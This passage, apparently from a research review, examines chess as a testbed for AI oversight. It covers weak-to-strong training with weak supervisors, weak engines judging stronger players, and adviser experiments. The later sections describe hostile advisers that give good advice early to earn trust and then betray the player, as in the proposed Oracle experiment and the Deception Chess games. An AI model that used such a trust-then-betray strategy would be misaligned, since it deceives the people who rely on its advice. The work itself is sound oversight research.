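The closest match is Uzunoğlu and colleagues' work, which again used small language models as supervisors. Each supervisor trained briefly on 10,000 correct answers, and each student then made one training pass through 50,000 puzzles labeled by the supervisor. The table shows the students trained on a random selection of labels, without the paper's filter. The last column gives the PGR instead of the paper's own measure of recovery.

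| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 28.5% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 67% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 6.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
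| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |

The Qwen3 supervisor was wrong on about 93% of puzzles, yet its largest student came within 2 percentage points of the ceiling. In OpenAI's experiment, very weak supervisors were almost useless. The answer format may explain much of the difference. The untrained models scored 0%, often because they failed to write a valid move, and models can learn to write one even from wrong labels. Training a copy of the student on random legal moves would measure this effect, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. A chess network that chooses among legal moves avoids the problem, which is a good reason to use one as the student.

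Bootstrapping, which uses each trained student as the supervisor of the next larger model, also helped less here. It improved the three largest students by 0.5 to 3.1 points when the labels were unfiltered. With the filter, it raised the largest student from 44.1% to 48.2%.

### A design with graded players

The experiment below is a proposal that replaces the small language models with supervisors from a strength ladder.

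About 60,000 positions, one from each game, are enough for fine-tuning. They should come mostly from ordinary play and cover a range of difficulty. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct answers to easy puzzles, the models improved on average but did no better than before on puzzles rated above 2000. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out mathematics problems with wrong labels can also leave the student weak on hard questions, and can lower the quality of the questions that remain.

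Fine-tuning starts with a student that can already play. A student trained from random weights needs a much larger training set. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained this way on 10,000 games, or roughly half a million positions.

**2. Splitting the positions before labelling.** EleutherAI used four separate sets: gold labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and gold labels for the test. An engine or a Maia network can already play, so the first set is unnecessary unless the supervisor has to learn a new kind of answer. The other three sets could be, for example, 50,000 positions for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for the test.

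Every supervisor should label the same positions, because otherwise a difference between students could come from the positions rather than the supervisors. The supervisors should also answer the test positions, so that the experimenter can measure how often a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes. In OpenAI's chess experiment, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often.

**4. Train a fresh copy of the student for each supervisor.** All copies start from the same weights and train on the same positions in the same order for the same number of steps.

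**5. The ceiling needs the same training conditions as the student.** It should be trained on gold labels for the same positions, in the same form. Its performance can depend heavily on the number of labels. In the study by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 4.0% of puzzles after 5,000 gold labels, 28.4% after 10,000 and 38.7% after 25,000. If the ceiling is still rising steeply as labels are added, it reflects the training budget more than the student's ability, so it is worth training the ceiling on two or three different numbers of labels.

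**Step 6** is to score everything on the test positions, including the supervisors, the untrained students and the ceilings. Matches played before and after training would show whether a student had lost playing strength, as the Leela network BT4 did.

Another control takes little extra work. For each supervisor, the experimenter replaces some of the gold labels with random legal moves until the set is exactly as accurate as the supervisor's labels. Training a student on this set shows how much the same error rate harms the student's performance when the errors have no pattern.

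Burns and colleagues did something similar with simple classifiers on science questions. When the student could reproduce every error of its supervisor, it scored barely higher than the supervisor. It scored much higher when the errors were just as frequent but random. When they added random errors to the reproducible ones, the student scored about as well as the supervisor had before the random errors were added.

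Three supervisors and two students require six main runs, six runs with random errors and two ceiling runs. Doing each run three times brings the total to 42.

The experimenter should also measure how similar each supervisor is to the untrained student, such as by how often they make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied this similarity in 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the student's gain depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other. A Maia-2 supervisor and a Maia-3 student learned from the same kind of games, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

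A student that accepts a rating as input may already be able to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of this by writing the weak label into the student's prompt, and the average PGR on language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Maia-3 set to 1100 could probably predict many of an 1100-rated supervisor's moves. Using Maia-3 as the student is therefore a harder test than using Leela, and perhaps a more realistic one, because a future AI system may be very good at predicting what its human overseers will say.

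### What each form of label passes on

A supervisor can give a single move, a probability for every move, a value for the position or a preference between two moves. In the table, p is the student's probability for a move, q is the supervisor's, v is the student's estimate of the winning chance and z is the student's score for a move. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in scores into a probability.

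| Label | Example | Training loss | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | A | −log p(A) | How close the other moves came |
| Move distribution | A 45%, B 40%, C 15% | −Σ q(m) × log p(m) | How much worse one move is than another |
| Position value | 62% | (v − 0.62)² | Which move to play |
| Preference | A over B | −log σ(z_A − z_B) | Every other move, and the size of the difference |

The first two forms have very different effects when the supervisor narrowly prefers the wrong move. Suppose B is the best move and the student already prefers it, with probabilities of 30% for A, 60% for B and 10% for C. For a network with the usual softmax output, each training step changes a move's score in proportion to the label's probability for that move minus the student's. If the label is A alone, this difference is +0.70 for A and −0.60 for B. With the full distribution from the table, it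 is only +0.15 for A and −0.20 for B. Both labels favor the wrong move, but the full distribution shifts the student away from the correct one much less.

That benefit depends on how well the probabilities are calibrated. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive error bounds in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* which imply that a supervisor should be well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 40% confidence are right 40% of the time. Maia's probabilities may not be calibrated in this sense, since it gives a popular blunder a high probability. The experimenter can measure the gap between confidence and accuracy on gold-labelled positions and should report it with the results.

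A student trained on value labels learns the supervisor's judgment of how good a position is, including its consistent errors about particular kinds of position. Coarse labels hide the supervisor's small errors, but they also hide small differences between positions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) sorts Stockfish evaluations into nine classes, one of which runs from 50 to 200 centipawns. Two moves that lead to evaluations of 60 and 190 centipawns fall into the same class, although the Lichess formula gives them winning chances of 56% and 67%. The student has to choose moves by comparing the positions they lead to, so these labels would not help it choose between those two.

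Preference labels are the form closest to how people rate chatbot answers. In OpenAI's version of that task, the label was the probability that one answer was better than another, and students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and seldom more than 20%. The task differs from chess in too many ways to attribute the low recovery to the form of the label. In chess, pairs of plausible moves distinguish supervisors better than pairs of random legal moves. Many random pairs contain a sensible move and a blunder, and supervisors of quite different strength will label those pairs the same way.

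No published work appears to have compared all four forms of label from a weak chess supervisor. The labels contain different amounts of information. A preference answers one yes-or-no question, while naming one of 30 legal moves can give almost as much information as five such answers. Running the comparison once with equal numbers of positions and once with equal numbers of labels would help separate the effect of the labels' form from that of their quantity, as it did for the Stockfish labels of Ruoss and colleagues.

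### Reading a grid of results

The numbers in this table are invented and describe three supervisors and two students on 5,000 test positions. Before training, the small student finds the right move in 33% of positions and the large one in 48%.

| Supervisor (invented) | Student | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 30% | Small | 36% | 60% | 20% | ±6 points |
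| Weak, 30% | Large | 37% | 75% | 16% | ±4 points |
| Medium, 45% | Small | 51% | 60% | 40% | ±11 points |
| Medium, 45% | Large | 57% | 75% | 40% | ±6 points |
| Strong, 58% | Small | 59% | 60% | 50% | ±83 points |
| Strong, 58% | Large | 66% | 75% | 47% | ±9 points |

The highest PGR in the table is the least informative. The small student trained by the strong supervisor gained 1 percentage point out of a possible 2. Its PGR would be 100% if it had got 50 more of the 5,000 positions right, and zero if it had got 50 fewer right. For the large student trained by the weak supervisor, a change of 50 positions would move the PGR by about 2 percentage points.

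The margins come from the approximation

margin = 1.96 × √(V_student + PGR² × V_ceiling + (1 − PGR)² × V_supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where V = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of positions. The formula treats the three scores as independent, although all the players answer the same positions. A better method is to resample the test positions, like the games in a rating tournament, and recompute the PGR each time. Neither method covers chance differences between training runs, which is why each run needs repeating. Where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only a few times the margin on a single score, it is clearer to report the gain in percentage points and leave the PGR out.

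Training with the weak supervisor lowered the large student's accuracy from 48% to 37%, yet its PGR was 16%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained score, which would give −41% here. With the medium supervisor, the same student improved from 48% to 57%, even though the supervisor was less accurate than the untrained student. Publishing only the PGR column would hide whether training helped or harmed the student.

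The table should also include negative PGR values. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines PGR so that it cannot fall below zero, so a student that does worse than its supervisor scores zero, the same as one that copies it perfectly. This makes averages over many pairs too high.

In this invented grid, the better supervisor always produces the better student, but that is not true in general. For linear students, Li and Cai prove that if the experimenter combines several supervisors and weights each by its own error, the student's avoidable error can be arbitrarily many times larger than with the best weights. Finding good weights requires some gold labels. The number needed depends on the number of supervisors and how their answers differ, and does not grow with the size of the student's internal representation.

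### Errors in the setup and how to check for them

If the student has already learned from stronger play, a high PGR is weak evidence that the labels taught it anything new. An experimenter can first check whether the gains come from moves the student already rated highly before training on the labels. A stronger check is to repeat the experiment with a student whose training data the experimenter has controlled from the start. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* trained chess models with 1 to 160 million parameters on Lichess games, and an experimenter could train a student the same way on games by weak players only.

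A student can improve on its supervisor without having seen labelled examples beforehand. Burns and colleagues also tested image models that had learned from pictures without labels. Two of these students, supervised by a weak image classifier, recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

**The supervisor and student share games with each other or with the test.** Suppose a supervisor has trained on the gold answers to some of the positions it later labels. Its accuracy is 55% on the labelled positions but only 45% on the test set. A student that only matches the accuracy of its labels scores 55% on the test set. If the ceiling is 75%, its PGR is 33%, although it has corrected none of the supervisor's errors. Comparing the supervisor's accuracy on the labelled and test positions would expose this.

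The best prevention is to take all positions from games later than anyone's training data. *UniMaia* trained on games from 2013 to 2022 and kept those from 2023 for testing. But positions can still repeat across dates. Ruoss and colleagues took their test games from a different month, and 14.7% of the test positions still occurred in the training set, mostly from the first few moves. They kept these so that the test would resemble real play. An oversight experiment should report scores with and without the repeated positions.

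According to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), the raw Lichess file lists each puzzle's position before the opponent's last move. A search for duplicate puzzles that doesn't play this move first compares the wrong positions and can miss real duplicates.

**The puzzles accept only one answer, so good alternatives count as errors.** Of the moves that Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter accepted but the puzzle file counted as wrong, 66.1% led to a winning mate. *ChessArena* treats any of the three moves with the highest winning chances as a top move, but when only one move is good, this also rewards two bad ones. It is safer to rescore all the players by win-probability loss and see whether their order changes.

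**The gold labels come from the same engine as the supervisor.** A depth-limited Stockfish and a full-strength one use the same evaluation network. If the network overrates an attack, both may choose the same wrong move, which is then scored as correct for the supervisor and any student that copies it. Lichess puzzles have the same problem, because their makers checked the positions with Stockfish 12 to 15 at 40 million nodes each, as *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* reports. So do DeepMind's search-free networks when used as students, since they learned from Stockfish 16.

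The experimenter can rescore the test set with a long Leela search, and with tablebases where they apply. If the PGR drops noticeably with the new scores, part of the original result came from shared errors. The experimenter should also report results separately for positions on which the two engines disagree.

A student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns its supervisor's mistakes, sometimes within a single pass through the data. Yao and colleagues' theoretical analysis similarly finds that too much optimization makes the student rely too heavily on the weak labels. Stopping at the best point helps, but finding that point requires gold labels, which a real overseer would not have. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point with gold labels gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than choosing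 it with weak labels. On preferences between chatbot answers, the gain was about 5 points.

The remedy is to fix the number of training steps in advance, as in OpenAI's chess experiment, or to stop when agreement with held-out weak labels no longer improves, as EleutherAI did. Publishing the gold accuracy throughout training shows how much accuracy a better stopping rule could add.

Gold labels can also affect the results through smaller decisions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried three ways of sampling answers from each model and reported the best result, which favours models whose scores vary most between settings. Choosing the sampling method on the validation set avoids this problem. The researchers also trained their filter on gold-labelled puzzles of the same kind as the test puzzles, so students trained on filtered labels had indirect help that the others lacked. To account for this help,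 the experimenter can train another student on the unfiltered weak labels plus the filter's gold labels, and compare it with the student trained on filtered labels.

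## Using weak-strong pairs for judging, advice and shared play

Weak-strong pairs can be used for more than training on labels. A weak player can grade a stronger player's moves, choose between proposals, follow advice or take over a game halfway through. In most of these roles the result depends on what the weak player does next, as it does when a person acts on advice from an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

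### A weak engine grading world champions

In 2006, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used Crafty, an engine rated about 2620, to compare 14 world chess champions, many of them stronger than the engine. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes how Crafty searched positions from the championship matches to a depth of 12 half-moves. A champion's score was the average difference between Crafty's evaluations of its own preferred move and the move played. José Raúl Capablanca had the best score and Wilhelm Steinitz the worst.

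Søren Riis, another computer scientist, objected in ChessBase's *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that this measures only how closely a champion's play matches Crafty's. By that standard, Crafty would come first and much stronger engines would do badly. His example was a bishop move with which Garry Kasparov decisively beat Nigel Short in 2001. Crafty did not rank the move among its top 20 and penalized Kasparov by more than two pawns for it.

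Guid and Bratko answered such objections with a simple model. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the judge finds it with probability c. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves, the judge will report an accuracy of

p′ = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

The first term covers positions where the player and the judge both find the best move, and the second covers positions where they make the same mistake. With ten inferior moves and a judge that is right 70% of the time, players with true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% appear to have accuracies of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. The judge underestimates all three players but ranks them correctly, and the weakest player gets no advantage from being as strong as the judge.

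In this model, p′ rises with p whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), so any judge better than random guessing gets the order right given enough data. A weaker judge needs more data. If it is right only 30% of the time, the top two players appear to have 27.7% and 25.4%, and separating them as reliably takes about seven times as many positions.

The model fails when the player and the judge share mistakes. Suppose the 70% player gives the judge's answer, right or wrong, in 27% of positions and answers independently in the rest. Its true accuracy is still 70%, but the judge gives it the same score as the 90% player. A student trained on a supervisor's labels is likely to share the supervisor's mistakes, so that supervisor is a poor judge of whether the student has improved.

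To test whether the ranking of champions depended on Crafty's strength, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated it at lower search depths, starting from 2 half-moves. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, whose scores stood apart from the rest, kept their places at every depth, while champions with similar scores changed places. In 100 random samples of 500 positions each, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the sample-depth combinations. Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta argued in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that there was no reason to treat the study's order at depth 12 as definitive and that at most the outliers seemed established.

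Three stronger engines later put Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz in the same order at every depth. The choice of engine mattered for more closely matched players. Crafty always ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov, while the stronger Rybka 3 ranked them the other way round. Even Capablanca's lead is hard to interpret, because his style led to simpler positions in which anyone would make fewer mistakes.

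A weak judge can therefore detect large differences between stronger players if it sees enough of their moves and does not share their errors. It should also search to the same depth throughout. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, showed that evaluations from different depths are not directly comparable, since an engine's evaluation of a won position tends to keep rising as it searches deeper. Even with these precautions, the judge is not reliable on a single move, as Kasparov's bishop move illustrates.

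### Choosing between two players' moves

Between 2005 and 2008, teams of a person and an engine, known as centaurs, consistently won a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments, although engines were already stronger than people. Some of these players said it helped to know when to trust the engine and when to trust themselves. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such a team with the 1900 version of Maia and a Leela network playing without search. A manager chose between their moves when they disagreed.

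In the main experiment, Maia and Leela were of similar strength and the opponent was Stockfish 11 at depth 1. Each score below comes from 1,000 games.

| Who chooses the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert manager, Stockfish 14 at depth 1 | 0.48 |
| Expert manager at its best depth | 0.50 |
| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.80 |

The expert manager evaluated both proposed moves and chose the one it scored higher. At depth 15, the same engine playing alone would have scored 0.94 against this opponent, but the team it managed never scored above 0.50. By the Elo formula, the best expert raised the team's rating by about 70 points compared with Maia alone.

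Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". The expert judges each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will play it. Suppose one move leads to a sharp position that an expert would win 90% of the time. The team finds the right continuation only half the time. Its winning chance is 90% when it does and 20% when it doesn't, so it wins 55% of the time on average. Another move leads to a quiet position that the expert would win 70% of the time and the team 65%. The expert picks the sharp move, although the team would do better with the quiet one. Searching deeper makes the expert's estimate of its own chances more accurate but doesn't correct this error.

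The researchers trained the manager on game results. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, they played the game out once from each proposed move, with the current manager making the later choices, and used the results to train the next version. Although this manager saw only the board and not the two proposed moves, the team it managed was about 100 Elo points stronger than Maia alone. The paper reports that it beat the best expert by almost three standard errors, but this calculation appears to treat the expert's score as exact. Allowing for chance in both scores brings the lead closer to two standard errors, which is modest evidence that the trained manager was better.

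Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to find out why the network chose Maia or Leela in a given position. Though nobody had taught it the rules, the network gave extra attention to pieces under attack. It gave no extra attention to the moves that Maia or Leela was about to propose. This suggests that it had learned which kinds of position suit each player, although attention is an indirect measure of what a network uses. It chose Maia more often later in the game and when the opponent had fewer captures available, but no single feature predicted its choice well. A second network that saw only simple features, such as material and king mobility, still raised the team's score to 0.47.

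The oracle is a less realistic comparison because it had a copy of the opponent and could play out the game from both moves before choosing one. Against a predictable opponent, that is more like replaying a game until something works than judging a move. Its score of 0.80 shows that the two players' proposals often include a winning line, but a manager that can't see how the game will turn out may never find most of these lines.

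The researchers then kept Maia fixed and used three successively stronger Leela networks. At the smallest gap in strength, both managers still improved on Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. At the two larger gaps, neither helped. The researchers also strengthened the opponent each time to keep Leela's own score near 0.5, so some of the decline may be due to stronger opponents being better able to punish Maia's mistakes.

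The oracle still produced gains at every gap in strength, choosing the weaker player only occasionally. A much weaker partner may still have the better move in a few important positions, but the manager has to distinguish these from the many positions where following that partner would be a mistake.

### When a little help goes a long way

The value of a few well-chosen moves is clearer when a stronger player supplies them. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, a strong engine replaced a few of a weaker engine's moves. One intervention per game, timed by a simple threshold rule, raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.66. A method that weighed using the help now against saving it for later raised the score to 0.71 with one intervention and 0.82 with two.

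When help is this rare, the weaker player makes nearly all the other moves, so the adviser has to consider what that player will do next. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) tested this with models of human chess players. When the adviser could step in only rarely, accounting for the moves the person was likely to play next clearly improved results. When it stepped in often, recommending the best move became nearly as good or better, because the game depended less on the person's own play. The curse of knowledge would predict this pattern. However, the study assumed that people always follow the advice, and much of its evidence comes from simulated games.

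Real players may find the best move hard to use even when they accept it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players, especially non-experts, cannot follow. A strong partner could avoid this problem by choosing moves that a weaker player can build on.

### Playing on from a stronger partner's moves

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built partners of this kind and tested them in two team games. Each team had a strong player and a copy of Maia 1100. In the tag-team game, a coin flip before every move decided which player would make it, and the two could not consult. In hand and brain, the strong player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose a move with a piece of that type.

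The opposing team's strong player was Leela, this time with a search of 1,500 positions per move and a rating of roughly 3050. The researchers created three adapted partners:

- The *tree* partner searches ahead using only Maia's own network, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- The *expector* has models of the other players. In the tag-team game it considers five candidate moves and, for each, averages the winning chance over the four possible results of the next two coin flips.
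- The *attuned* partner is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each partner's share of the points against Leela. In the team games, Maia 1100 was the weak player on both sides.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, one against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
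| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 5–13% |
| A second Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Every adapted partner won the team games and lost heavily in ordinary chess. The second Maia did poorly, so being weaker and more like its teammate was not enough for a partner to do better than Leela.

In the tag-team games, the expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the expector's Maia lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21. The 0.84 points saved on Maia's moves were four times the extra 0.21 points lost on the expector's own.

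Some of that difference came from harming the other team. Hamade and colleagues tested a version of the expector that looked only one half-move ahead, so it could set traps for the opposing Maia but not plan for its own, and it scored 62.5%. Another version assumed the opponent's reply would always come from Leela, so it could only help its partner. It scored 57%, which is the more relevant figure for oversight. The researchers describe their engines' moves as more intelligible to weaker players, but most of the expector's advantage may have come from exploiting a weak opponent.

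The results for hand and brain were similar. The tree partner had the best score even though it made its own Maia's moves slightly worse on average, because it caused larger mistakes on the other side. Maia playing alone still scored 40% against Leela and Maia together, so having a superhuman player name the piece added surprisingly little, about 70 Elo points.

Hamade and colleagues then replaced Maia as the weak player with Stockfish 8, limited to 25 nodes per move, which made it about as strong as Maia 1100.

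| Expector designed for | Score with Maia 1100 | Score with weak Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 44% |
| Weak Stockfish | 43.5% | 55% |

The capability gap was about the same in all four cases, yet each expector won with the partner it was designed for and lost with the other. Adapting to a weak partner evidently requires knowing what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many. An approximate model can be enough if it resembles the partner. With models of 23 individual Lichess players as partners, an expector that used the nearest general Maia network scored a median of 53.3% and was clearly ahead with 18 of them. The study included no human players.

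### Friendly and hostile advisers

The partners so far all tried to help the weak player, but *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which the adviser may not. Before each game, the player is randomly assigned either an adviser that tries to help the player win or one that tries to make the player lose. Both advisers are far stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows the probability of each type but not which one is giving the advice.

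All the participants would at first be programs trained through self-play, and people could later take the player's role. The opponent would train separately so that it did not learn to take the advisers into account. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, which would show when the advice had an effect. The experimenter could vary the skill gap, the length of the messages and whether the player could ask questions. The main result would be the minimum probability that the adviser is friendly at which the player stops ignoring it. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40% worse news for future oversight than one of 20%.

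The threshold depends on the position as well. Suppose the player cannot judge the advice at all. Following it raises the chance of winning by g if the adviser is friendly and lowers it by h if the adviser is hostile. With a probability p that the adviser is friendly, following the advice pays when

p > h / (g + h)

In an even position where a friendly adviser would add 40 percentage points to the player's chance of winning and a hostile one would take away 40, following the advice improves the player's chances on average only if the adviser is more than 50% likely to be friendly. In a nearly lost position with a 5% chance of winning, a hostile adviser can take away at most 5 points. If a friendly one could add 35, following the advice helps on average whenever the adviser is more than 12.5% likely to be friendly. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest leaving such positions out of the analysis,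 since a player who follows advice in desperation shows nothing about how to evaluate advice.

A better player would try to work out from the advice whether the adviser is friendly or hostile. Miller and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game of doors, one hiding a large prize, one a small prize and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors in turn and gets advice before each. A friendly adviser can prove itself by pointing to the large prize first, because a hostile adviser would not give that prize away just to keep the player from the small one. But if another door hides a trap that works only in the second round and does more harm than the large prize does good, a hostile adviser will also point to the large prize first, to gain the player's trust. Good advice in the first round then no longer proves that the adviser is friendly.

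Chess resembles the version with the trap, because one bad move can outweigh twenty good ones. Chess also limits the hostile adviser, since too much good advice may give the player a position that is easy to win without help. Miller and colleagues did not run the experiment, so the relative strength of these two effects is unknown.

In 2023, a group of volunteers tried a related format, called Deception Chess, with people. The design had a weak player, a stronger opponent, and three advisers stronger than both. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose. In practice, a chess bot played the opponent, and the organizer never got beyond two games.

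| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Bot | Estimated at 1200–1300 | Officially 1400, probably weaker |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Result for the player | Win | Loss |

The ratings in the two columns come from different scales. In the first game, the player won without identifying the honest adviser. When asked afterwards, the player thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The dishonest pair mostly gave good advice in the first half of the game to earn trust, and one of them talked the player out of a poor queen move that the honest adviser had recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed a sacrifice to reach a simpler, winning endgame, but the player rejected it as too suspicious.

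The second player had the opposite problem. Short of time, the player followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a rook despite the honest adviser's protest, and lost the queen. After the game, the player was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture had been lying. The player had also misunderstood some of the chess notation and thought only one adviser was dishonest.

The larger skill gap may have made the second game harder, since the advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with a beginner and otherwise had to rely on general principles. But two games are too few to separate the effect of the gap from confusion, time pressure and luck. They are more useful as a trial of the method, which showed that winning and detecting deception need separate measures and that players should practise the notation and rules before the first game that counts.

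### How far results from games carry over

Chess lacks much of what makes oversight difficult. Maia and Leela do not argue, flatter or threaten. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their advisers would not prepare anyone for a system that could manipulate people into acting against their own interests. The goal of chess is also fixed, whereas people who ask an AI system for a research plan or a policy may not know exactly what they want. A strong engine can settle most disputes about a chess move, but people may never agree on whether a plan or policy was good. Bad advice in chess often becomes apparent within a few moves, while on a long project that might take years.

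Experimenters choose games because they leave out complications that make a judge's errors hard to explain. If a weak judge sides with the wrong adviser in a policy debate, the cause could be a lack of knowledge, a persuasive speaker or a question with no clear answer. In chess, an experimenter can change one player's strength, keep everything else the same and count the errors. The numbers will not apply directly to other tasks. Engels and colleagues modelled oversight success as a function of the Elo gap and estimated that, at a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games.

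The reply is sound in principle, but experiments so far have only partly used this control. The centaur study strengthened the opponent along with the team's better player, and the two Deception Chess games differed in almost everything. The results with weak Stockfish show that the kind of weakness matters too, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the gap should keep it as similar as possible, for instance by taking all the weak players from one skill-conditioned network.

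Explanations are more likely than scores to carry over from games to other tasks. In any field, an expert who judges a plan by how well they would carry it out themselves can give a beginner poor advice. A hostile adviser has a reason to give good advice at first wherever one later betrayal is worth more than all the earlier help. Neither argument depends on the rules of chess, though how often these failures occur will vary by task.

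Experimenters could also add some of the missing features one at a time. Language models with access to an engine could serve as advisers and argue for their moves. The weak player could judge a single move without playing the game on, which would remove the evidence that comes from hindsight. An engine could still score the verdicts out of the participants' sight. Experimenters could then run the same positions with and without arguments to measure how much persuasion helps or harms a judge of a given strength. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, notes that confidence and reliance on advice have been studied much less in artificial players than in people, so even the version without arguments would be new research.
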